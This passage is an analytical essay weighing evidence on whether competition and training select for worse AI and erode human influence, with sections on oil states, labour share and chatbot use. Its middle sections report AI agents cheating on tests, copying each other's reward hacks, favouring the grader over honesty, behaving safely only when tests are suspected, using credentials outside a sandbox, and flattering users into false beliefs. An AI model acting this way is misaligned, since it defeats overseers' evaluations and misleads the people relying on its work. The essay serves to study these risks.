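These would be useful, but most of them measure how much AI does, not how much control people have lost. Laws, for example, were becoming more complicated long before AI. Two furniture makers where AIs make 95% of purchasing decisions would also score the same, even if one still employs two experienced buyers who could take over within a day and nobody at the other knows the suppliers any more.

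*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people really use chatbots, deals with a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. It counts relying on an AI's advice as disempowerment only if the advice leaves someone with a distorted view of reality, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. The study also points out that people will probably compete with teams of people and AIs before they compete with autonomous agents. The clerk at the sawmill might lose orders to another clerk with a good AI assistant, and a count of decisions made by AIs alone would miss this.

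### What it lost

The process Hendrycks describes can start only if Lewontin's three conditions hold. Kulveit and colleagues include no comparable conditions in their six claims. They explain why human influence might decline, but leave it to further research to find the thresholds beyond which people can't recover it. This makes it harder to say what would count as the process starting or people stopping it.

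The loss is smaller than it looks, because Hendrycks's critics accept that AIs may meet those conditions but dispute the strength and direction of selection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a useful test for the end of the 2025 story. People are permanently disempowered only if they have lost the practical ability to shape important goals and challenge decisions, with no realistic way of ever getting it back. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules, so heavy use of AI would not be enough to disempower them permanently. By this test, the furniture maker with two experienced buyers is safer than the other one, although AIs make as many of its decisions.

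The loss of laboratory tests is more serious. If Hendrycks is right, deception and resistance to shutdown will become more common among the AIs people keep using, unless people do enough to correct the trend. Researchers can check this by giving ten successive models the same test, although clever AIs might recognise it. But no laboratory can build a state that doesn't need taxpayers. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues set up small markets of AI agents, but such markets show how agents respond to incentives, not whether a parliament would neglect citizens it no longer needed. The people with the best tools for studying AI can therefore do little to check the 2025 argument.

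It is also harder to say who is to blame. In the selfish version of the furniture firm, the owner could sue the company that sold her the agents, but in the obedient version the managers, the software company and the customers have all behaved reasonably. Critch and Russell give harms of this kind their own category, "diffusion of responsibility". Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. American prosecutors later charged one trader with contributing to the crash, but it also depended on the reactions of many other firms' programs.

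The lack of a culprit is a political disadvantage, since people organise more easily against an opponent than against an incentive, but it is no reason to think the argument false. Hendrycks's culprits are also less clear than they first appear. He admits that AIs are not solely responsible for many of his examples of selfish behaviour, such as automation that puts people out of work. The 2025 account also has some people to blame, because some companies will lobby against rules they know to be useful. Jedlička expects open conflict between people whose living depends on AI, including employees of AI companies and their suppliers, and people who have lost their jobs or independence to it, which would give each side someone to blame.

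### Do firms and states evolve?

Kulveit and colleagues rely on selection among institutions to explain why nobody could opt out, but they don't model it. They wouldn't need a model if everybody wanted the savings from AI, because each manager would then choose to replace people. They need selection to account for those who would refuse, such as an owner who would rather keep her human suppliers.

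Her survival depends on how much her principles cost in total. If timber makes up a third of her costs, paying a quarter of one per cent more for it raises them by less than 0.1%, and her rivals would hardly gain. If she made the same choice in hiring, design and transport, her costs might rise by 10%. With a profit margin of 5%, she would soon have to abandon her principles or close. A model of selection among firms would therefore need figures for the cost of keeping people and how much of that cost customers would accept.

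Firms meet Lewontin's conditions. They differ in how much they rely on people, they keep their habits from year to year, and some grow while others fail. States are a weaker case because there are only about 200 of them and conquest has rarely eliminated one since 1945. A state that kept its human officials might become poorer than its neighbours but survive. For states, nearly all the change would have to come through the Price equation's second term, as leaders copied their rivals or acted out of fear of falling behind. That fear can spread a practice quickly, but it can also fade if leaders change their minds about their rivals.

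Practices can also survive for reasons other than fitness. Jedlička gives the example of railways. An Act of Parliament settled Britain's dispute over track width in 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War did much to replace more than twenty widths with one standard. Once everyone had built trains to fit, switching was too expensive, whether or not another width would have been better. Similarly, a country that automated its courts early might be stuck with automated courts, and one that required human judges might keep them long after machines were cheaper.

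*Organizing Intelligence* (November 2026) formally models how firms choose between people and machines. The outcome depends on how the industry is organised. Where firms employ both, the human share of their work falls smoothly as AI improves. Where some firms use only people and others only machines, a small improvement in AI can make the whole industry switch to machines, eliminating the human-only firms at once. In one of the model's examples, AI progress also makes firms larger. This raises the wages of the people who coordinate the work at first, then lowers them as AI improves further.

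The model is about firms and compares stable outcomes, so it can't show whether states would follow or how long the change between outcomes would take. But it shows that the gradual losses in the 2025 argument need not look gradual. Someone who tracked the average share of human work would get years of warning in an industry of mixed firms. In a divided industry, that share might barely change until the human-only firms disappeared, and rising pay for coordinators might look like a sign that people were becoming more valuable.

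## Evidence on whether selection is making AIs worse

Hendrycks predicts that traits such as deception will become more common because they help an AI to spread. Evidence of this selection has to show that variants with such a trait spread faster than variants without it, and that they do so partly because of the trait. Finding the trait in a model isn't enough, since it might be a side effect of training that developers will soon remove.

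Most of the measurements are of cheating, which is easier to count than deception or a wish for power.

### How often current models cheat

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, where a model has to find a hidden "flag" within set limits. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside those limits or did something the rules explicitly banned. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI used an AI monitor to review the runs, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

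The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from 475 runs per model: 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. With that many runs, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about four percentage points, so the three OpenAI models show no clear sign that cheating is becoming more common from one release to the next, or that OpenAI was selecting against it.

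According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI attributes much of the cheating to how developers trained each model, including its safety training, and not only to the model's ability. This helps Boudry and Friederich's case, because developers can change how they train models.

The news site Forkast reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. OpenAI released the model anyway. But in tests that the security startup Gray Swan published in December 2026, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of any model tested. The two sets of tests are too different to show how much OpenAI had improved, but a leading model evidently doesn't have to cheat often.

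### Cheating that passes from agent to agent

Hendrycks lists imitation as one way for AIs to inherit traits, and the best evidence on it comes from programming tasks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to get round the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test.

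Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code from the previous round, marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

However, a third of the agents in these teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no teammate's example to follow. The cause was a sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence. So this trait first appeared because of how people had described success, and then it spread.

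One experiment comes close to isolating whether cheating spread because it was fitter. Vaid showed agents the same cheat with and without an extra line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. The line reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The code was identical, so the difference came from the cheat's apparent success. Even so, copying remained common after the cheat had visibly failed. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway. Agents can still learn how to cheat from a rejected cheat, and a developer who only counts rejections would miss this.

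Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. No code was marked as accepted. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, growing by about 40% a round. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share of cheaters after three rounds was only 12%.

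The trait did not last, however. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Retention, one of Lewontin's three conditions, depended almost entirely on the conversation or the shared record here, and the models' weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) never changed.

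Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Hu and colleagues, whose work Vaid cites, had found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of companies may depend on the task or the model version. Training seems able to affect how readily a model follows a teammate's bad example.

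Researchers at Google DeepMind saw similar behaviour without planting a cheater. They set 100 agents to work on mathematical proofs, and one agent discovered a flaw in the automatic checker. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. Agents had genuinely solved 37 problems before this. According to the technology site tbreak, the exploit helped them "solve" the other 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, for example by checking the false proofs and warning other agents, but they could not remove the proofs.

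This was selection in Lewontin's sense. Proofs varied, agents copied them, and the false ones spread faster because they were easier to produce and the checker accepted them. But it happened in a small system that people had built and could switch off. The researchers could have stopped the spread by repairing the checker, whereas no one could repair every checker in a market where thousands of companies used faulty ones of their own.

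### Selection inside training

Developers select behaviour on a much larger scale when they train a model by reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, a grader (often a program or another AI) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Here the answers are the variants, and an answer's fitness is the factor by which training changes its probability.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) prove that the Price equation describes this process exactly. If a trait belongs to the answer itself, the copying term is zero, and all the change comes from the covariance between the trait and the change in probability. A trait that earns no reward can therefore spread by what they call hitchhiking, as long as it tends to occur in answers that are rewarded.

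In an invented example, half of a model's answers are correct, and 80% of the correct answers sound confident but only 40% of the wrong ones do, so 60% of all answers sound confident. If training raises the share of correct answers to 90% and changes nothing else, 76% of all answers will sound confident. Confidence becomes more common because it is correlated with correctness, even though training didn't reward it and sounding confident didn't help answers get rewarded.

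They tested the equation on a small model that answered arithmetic questions with a hint from the user. The hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the version, and only correct answers earned a reward. The equation closely tracked changes in how strongly incorrect hints swayed the model.

It is hard to tell a hitchhiker, a trait that merely accompanies fitness, from a trait that itself increases fitness. Soubki and colleagues open with male long-tailed widowbirds, whose tail feathers are about half a metre long, and treat the tails as hitchhikers. But in the experiment they cite, males with artificially lengthened tails mated more successfully, so the tails themselves seem to have helped. The biologist showed this by changing only the tails. Researchers have rarely been able to change a trait like deception in isolation.

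The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar equation from population genetics to 318 training runs. The inputs, both measured before reinforcement learning begins, are how common a behaviour is and how much better it scores than the alternatives. With one constant fitted to a single run, the predicted and actual gains in reward had a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be perfect. The same method predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward systems.

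In an equation of this kind, each step multiplies the odds of a behaviour by about the same factor. If the factor is 1.1, as in the earlier illustration with loose and strict agents, a behaviour that starts in 1% of answers reaches half of them after 48 steps, and one that starts in 0.01% takes 97. Making a bad behaviour a hundred times rarer before training therefore only doubles the time it takes to spread this far, which helps if training ends before then. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies the starting frequency for the same reason.

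Both Hendrycks and his critics could cite these results. They confirm that selection inside training is strong enough to amplify traits nobody asked for. They also suggest that developers could predict which traits will spread and change the rewards in time, as a breeder would. But developers have to think of a trait before they can measure it, and most of the worrying traits are harder to score than a wrong answer in arithmetic.

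### Learning to please the grader

The most direct evidence that a dangerous trait grows during training comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AIs for deception. A model whose goal is a high score usually behaves like one whose goal is to do the task, because good graders reward good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents with those two preferences swapped.

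Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought the grader wanted. Across 14 other coding tests, the model also became more likely to side with the grader over users or developers during training, while how it weighed other authorities against each other changed comparatively little.

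These versions had no safety training, so the results don't show how the o3 that customers used would have behaved. A model that follows its grader can be very well behaved, as the 9% shows, and Boudry and Friederich might call it thoroughly domesticated. But it would have no reason to keep behaving well where it believed nobody was grading it, or where the grader was easy to fool.

The finding may also not generalize. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

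One possible explanation is that o3's training was more varied. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that help on every kind of task, such as working out what the grader wants, over tricks that help on only one. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out extremely rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough.

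Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* generalises the idea to AIs that pursue whatever gets them selected. It suggests that training might favour them over schemers, which behave well only to serve some hidden long-term goal. A schemer has to keep reasoning that good behaviour serves its goal, and training might gradually remove this extra step because it never changes what the AI does. This resembles Hendrycks's fitness convergence, but a developer's own grader could be enough to produce it, without fierce competition between companies or AIs that rewrite their own goals. The argument is still mostly theoretical. Experiments have produced one striking result, and an attempt to repeat it failed.

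It is also unclear how much one bad trait leads to others. Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat in training also became misaligned in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated this work with open models, which consistently learned to cheat. The cheating led to extreme misbehaviour in some tests and models but not others.

### What developers can correct

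Anthropic's test results suggest that developers can greatly reduce a bad trait. In November 2026, the company reported on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an AI away from other systems. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

That is a 92% fall between two versions of one model. In the illustration with loose and strict agents, correcting half of the loose ones in each generation was enough to eliminate a trait that doubled an agent's rate of copying. If the test measured the trait accurately, Anthropic had far more than enough control to outweigh any plausible competitive advantage.

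However, the UK institute found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment test. If the same was true in Anthropic's sandbox, and the model always behaved well when it had that thought, then all the breakouts, which occurred in 3.1% of scenarios, would have come from the other 4%, and the model would have broken out in 78% of those. Nothing in the results supports this extreme case. It shows only that if the thought of being tested changes what the model does, a rate of 3.1% in a test is compatible with almost any rate outside one.

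A model can also consider that something might be a test without believing that it is, and it might behave the same way whatever it concluded. But Anthropic said that the model voiced this suspicion more often than most of the company's recent models, and that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that training can in principle produce good behaviour that is limited to tests. In four controlled environments, language models learned shortcuts such as appearing safe only in situations that resembled a test. Sometimes their ordinary scores held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts were hard to remove once learned.

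Boudry and Friederich argued that an AI needs selfish motives before it has any reason to hide them, but the models in these environments needed only a flawed reward, one that didn't distinguish being safe from looking safe in a test. Boudry's example of the moth works the same way. However, the researchers built this flaw into the environments deliberately, so the paper can't show how often the flaw occurs in a company's training, or whether it occurred in Anthropic's.

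The best check would be to compare how often a model misbehaves in tests with how often it misbehaves in ordinary use, where it has less reason to suspect a test. If both rates fell across versions, the domestication reply would be much stronger. If only the rate in tests fell, developers would be selecting for models that recognise tests, even if nobody intended it.

### Do buyers avoid models that cheat?

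Hendrycks's argument is mainly about competition after release, where the evidence is weakest. Gray Swan's tracker, which covers 25 scenarios, shows that buyers have a real choice. Rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%.

Nobody can say whether cheating currently helps a model spread, hinders it or makes no difference. The tracker measures cheating, not sales, and is too recent to have affected sales much. Counts of downloads or text processed wouldn't settle the question either, because customers may choose a cheap, fast model even if it cheats often. Researchers would have to compare models of similar price and ability, or see whether customers left after a model's cheating became public.

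If those five models had equal shares of the market, the average cheating rate would be 25.3%. If use of the two worst models then grew by 10% while use of the others stayed the same, the average would rise to 26.5%. If Google instead moved every user of Gemini 3.8 Flash to a model that cheated as rarely as Gemini 4 Neon, the average would fall to 14.4%. That single decision would outweigh several rounds of fairly strong selection by buyers. Because the models differ so much, developers' habits probably matter more at present than customers' preferences.

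Developers respond to customers. Customers have more reason to avoid an agent that cheats than one that breaks the law on their behalf, because they don't want to pay for code that only appears to work. But they have to notice the cheating first. In the UK institute's tests, most models did not admit afterwards that they had done anything wrong, and a company that uses agents to save on staff will have fewer people to check the agents' work.

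In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes studied this kind of selection on a small scale by having language models play a game in which giving money away cost the donor less than it benefited the recipient. The richer half of each generation survived, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative than groups of GPT-4o agents. These models are long out of date, but the experiment showed early on that the same selection can have opposite results with different models. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues' simulated market, in which accuracy collapsed, is a successor to this experiment.

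Another successor, *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), presents a formal model in which people control the rewards. All copies of an agent follow one policy and face the same situation in each generation. Each copy can do the task or serve a second objective, such as staying within a limit, and people reward one or the other. If every copy makes the unrewarded choice in a generation, the whole line dies out.

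In the simplest version, copies that make the choice people reward double, and the rest disappear. Suppose people reward finishing the task 90% of the time and respecting the limit the other 10%. A line of copies that always finishes the task grows fastest at first, but disappears the first time people reward respecting the limit. The line that grows fastest in the long run makes each choice as often as people reward it.

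In this model, agents would become about as careful as buyers' rewards encouraged them to be. A company that praised speed on nine days and punished a broken rule on the tenth would select for agents that usually broke the rule. The result also depends on punishment being drastic. If people only complained about a broken limit and kept the agent, lineages that always finished the task would never die out, and careful agents would fall behind in the long run.

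## Evidence on whether institutions are coming to need people less

The 2025 argument depends on two claims about institutions, so perfectly careful AI agents would not weaken it. The first is that economies and states serve people because they need people, which political scientists have tested on countries that depend on oil revenue. The second is that AI is reducing that need, which should show up in figures on jobs, wages and taxes.

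### What oil money does to governments

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) compare AI income to oil in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* and expect a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to lose its incentive to look after its citizens. The strength of this comparison depends on the evidence about oil, which political scientists have disputed for 25 years.

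Ross (*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, 2001) ran one of the first careful statistical tests of whether oil hinders democracy, using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and tested whether its oil exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score five years later. He allowed for income, earlier score, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. A state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were worth about 45% of GDP, lost about 1.5 points because of oil alone.

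Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. Oil fields and mines employ few people for the money they earn, while farms employ many, so this is what one would expect if governments respond to the people they need. But oil money also tends to go to the state, while money from farm exports goes mostly to private owners. The difference might therefore be due to who gets the money rather than how many people it takes to earn it.

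Ross tested three explanations for oil's effect. A government with oil can tax people lightly, so they demand less in return. It can also buy support with public spending, or pay for a stronger army. Taxation is the explanation closest to the 2025 argument, but when he added the share of revenue that came from taxes to his model, the estimated effect of oil shrank by only 17%. Adding government spending reduced it by 7%, and adding military spending reduced it by 6%. The influence of taxation on democracy also faded when he looked two or three years ahead instead of one. He calls his evidence on causes suggestive.

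His model also implies that oil does less harm in rich countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people starts to export $10 billion of oil a year. The model predicts that it will lose 0.93 points if its income per person was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Most of the difference arises because the same oil makes up about 38% of the poorer economy and only 6% of the richer one. Wealth alone may therefore not protect the United States, where many of the leading AI companies operate. If AI came to provide 38% of a rich country's income, and Ross's equation applied, the predicted loss would be about as large as in the poor country.

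### Why the answer depends on the dates

Oil states could be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil, such as how their borders were drawn or who ruled them before anyone found it. Comparing each country only with itself at other times is one way to address this. Ross mentions in a footnote that when he did so, oil had no statistically significant effect.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) centred their challenge on this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They collected data going back to 1800 on 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. In eight of them, democracy tended to be weaker when resource income was higher. In 19 it tended to be stronger, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no general "resource curse", the harm that natural wealth supposedly does to a country.

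Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the producers' rate. The difference remained when Andersen and Ross compared each country with itself over time and allowed for worldwide trends.

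They also found a flaw in the country-by-country comparison. It made oil look harmless because many oil states became a little more democratic after the 1970s, but those states fell behind countries without oil, which became much more democratic over the same period.

Andersen and Ross think the change happened because governments began to receive most of the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a few large foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They argue that this income let rulers withstand the wave of democratisation that ended other dictatorships in the 1980s and 1990s, but admit that they can't prove this without better data on nationalisation.

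The effect is also modest. They estimate that oil explains about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, however, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on democracy, civil liberties or political rights in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*. *New evidence on the oil democracy nexus* reports a curse in the Middle East and North Africa but none in Latin America. Ross (2015) reviewed the field and concluded that most studies find some kind of curse, while a significant minority attribute it to statistical error.

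Guyana, which began producing oil in 2019 after an enormous discovery, is a recent test. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that oil has not fundamentally transformed the country's politics as the theory suggests. That is encouraging, but it may be too early to tell, because in Andersen and Ross's analysis the effect of oil over five years was almost five times as large as the effect over one year.

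### From oil to AI

If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did little political harm while private companies kept the profits. Private companies also receive most of the income from AI today. A government would become less dependent on its people only when it took that income, by owning the companies or taxing them heavily, even if its aim was to replace lost wages.

Ross's data can't show whether such taxes would have the same effect as oil money. His measure of taxation combined taxes on wages and sales with taxes on company profits, and states that relied on these taxes together tended to be more democratic. A tax on AI profits would fall in the same group even if the companies employed nobody. The 2025 argument depends on whether the taxpayers are people who can demand something in return, and in 2001 nobody needed to separate taxes on such people from ordinary company taxes.

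Oil income also seems to do more to preserve dictatorships than to end democracies. Andersen and Ross cite studies in which it kept autocracies from becoming democratic but had no average effect on existing democracies. If AI income works the same way, it is more likely to help China's government stay in power than to end elections in the United States. According to the 2025 argument, democracies would be at risk too, but the research on oil offers much less support for that.

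Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, which have spent much of their oil money on schools, hospitals and public jobs. Their citizens have little say in government but are far from destitute, so their situation is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

The research therefore supports a modest version of the first claim. A government that needs less of its people's money can more easily avoid sharing power with them, at least if it wasn't already doing so. But the studies can't test the more extreme case of a state that needs nobody.

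### Jobs, wages and taxes

American employment figures so far show little sign that the economy has stopped needing people. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. But hiring has stalled, and HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) records a small fall in the number of people on payrolls.

Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). American employers have laid off or dismissed roughly 1.7 million people a month in recent years, so the layoffs attributed to AI are about 0.3% of the total. Goldman also estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs above the previous trend. AI may therefore have created more jobs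 than companies say it has eliminated, although the builders will need other work when the data centres are finished.

Layoffs are a poor measure of whether firms need people less. A company might blame AI for job cuts because that sounds better than falling sales. It might also stop hiring without dismissing anyone, as the port's haulage firms could have done by waiting for their dispatchers to retire. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs of this in a 2025 study that Irwin and colleagues cite. Employment of early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of experienced workers in the same jobs held steady.

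Labour's share of income bears more directly on the 2025 argument. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at about 54% of output in the business sector outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. (The 60% that Kulveit and colleagues use is for the whole economy.) But most of the fall came before modern AI. By the bureau's earlier estimates, the share averaged about 64% from 1947 to 2000 and had dropped to about 58% by 2010. Economists have blamed trade, weaker unions, large firms with little competition and older kinds of automation. The latest figures are consistent with AI adding to the decline, but also with AI having little or no effect on it.

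A falling share can also recover. Irwin and colleagues describe "Engels' Pause", a period from about 1790 to 1830 when real wages in Britain stagnated while output per worker grew quickly. Wages later rose because the new factories needed workers. According to the 2025 argument, no such recovery would happen this time, but a few years of data aren't enough to distinguish a pause from a permanent decline.

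The state depends on people's work for much of its revenue. In the 2024 fiscal year, the US federal government raised about 84% of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes and only about 11% from taxes on company profits. Some income tax falls on investments, but most of the money from income and payroll taxes still comes from people's pay.

Irwin and colleagues quote a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

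maximum revenue = L / (1 + ε × L)

Here L is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people reduce their taxable work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, which is an invented value, the results are:

| Labour's share of income | Most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of GDP | Tax rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 77% |
| 54% | 43% | 79% |
| 30% | 26% | 87% |
| 10% | 10% | 95% |

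American governments at all levels collect about a quarter of GDP in taxes. If labour's share halved to 30%, taxes on work could in theory still raise that much, but only by taking 87% of everyone's pay. Long before then, a government would want to tax something else. Labour's share has so far fallen from 60% to 54%, which makes almost no difference, so the state's need for working taxpayers has barely changed.

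Even Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, still depends heavily on its engineers. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reported no significant speed-up in its own progress.

However, the figure counts code changes rather than the hours engineers spend on them. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 changes once took an engineer five hours each, or 5,000 hours in all. If 88% of them now take half an hour of an engineer's time and the rest take none, the total is 440 hours. The company would still need an engineer for 88% of the changes, but the same work would take 91% fewer hours of engineers' time. The company might respond by making many more changes instead of employing fewer engineers. DeepMind's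 figure would be more informative if the company reported it every year along with the hours engineers spent.

### When people hand their judgement to a chatbot

People could also lose influence while keeping their jobs, if they let AI form their opinions and make their decisions. The largest study of this, *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic wrote it with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

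Their definition of disempowerment covers harm to people's beliefs, value judgements and actions. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade her that the forest is scrubland, or press her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she otherwise wouldn't. Or she might ask it to write her public comment, then send it even though it doesn't express her view.

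Researchers can rarely tell a person's values from a transcript, so the study mostly measures the potential for harm. AI models read the conversations to protect privacy. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user regretting sending a message that Claude had written.

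| What the AI could distort | Example of a severe case | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

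These rates are low, but chatbots have many users. The researchers calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rate of actual harm is probably higher than the table shows, because someone who regrets taking advice may never tell the chatbot.

The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The AI sometimes agreed too readily with what users already suspected, for example by calling an ex-partner a narcissist or telling someone who felt persecuted that the evidence was "CONFIRMED". This was more common than making things up, which the AI seldom did. Some people asked the AI to write their romantic messages word for word, sent them,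 and came back for further instructions, and a few later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

The study looked at each conversation separately, so it doesn't show how many people are affected. If severe distortion of beliefs were spread evenly, someone who had five conversations a day would experience it about once every nine months. Probably, though, a small number of vulnerable people experience it repeatedly. This difference matters a great deal for the 2025 argument, because a society could probably cope more easily with a few people losing their judgement than with everyone losing a little of it.

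In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Even users who had clearly adopted a false belief gave above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average only where users had acted on the AI's advice or moral judgements and shown signs of harm, often because they regretted it. This partly supports the assumption in Harris's model that people may reward an AI partly because it has fooled them.

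The researchers also tested whether Anthropic's training would make the problem worse. For each of 360 invented prompts, they chose among up to 32 answers using a model that predicts which answers people will prefer. This didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much, so training on the model's scores wouldn't strongly favour such answers, but it wouldn't remove them either.

In the rated sample, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They also became more common within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal conversations can't fully explain the increase. It may also be that different people were leaving ratings, or that users had become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

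Sharma and colleagues connect these individual cases to the 2025 argument through competition. A person working with an AI may produce work that expresses human values less faithfully than a person working alone would. If people working with AI are faster or more capable, they will still outcompete those working alone, and more of the work that matters to the economy and culture will move away from what people want. The study doesn't measure whether this is happening at work. It covers one company's chatbot, and the harm it found was mostly in people's private lives.

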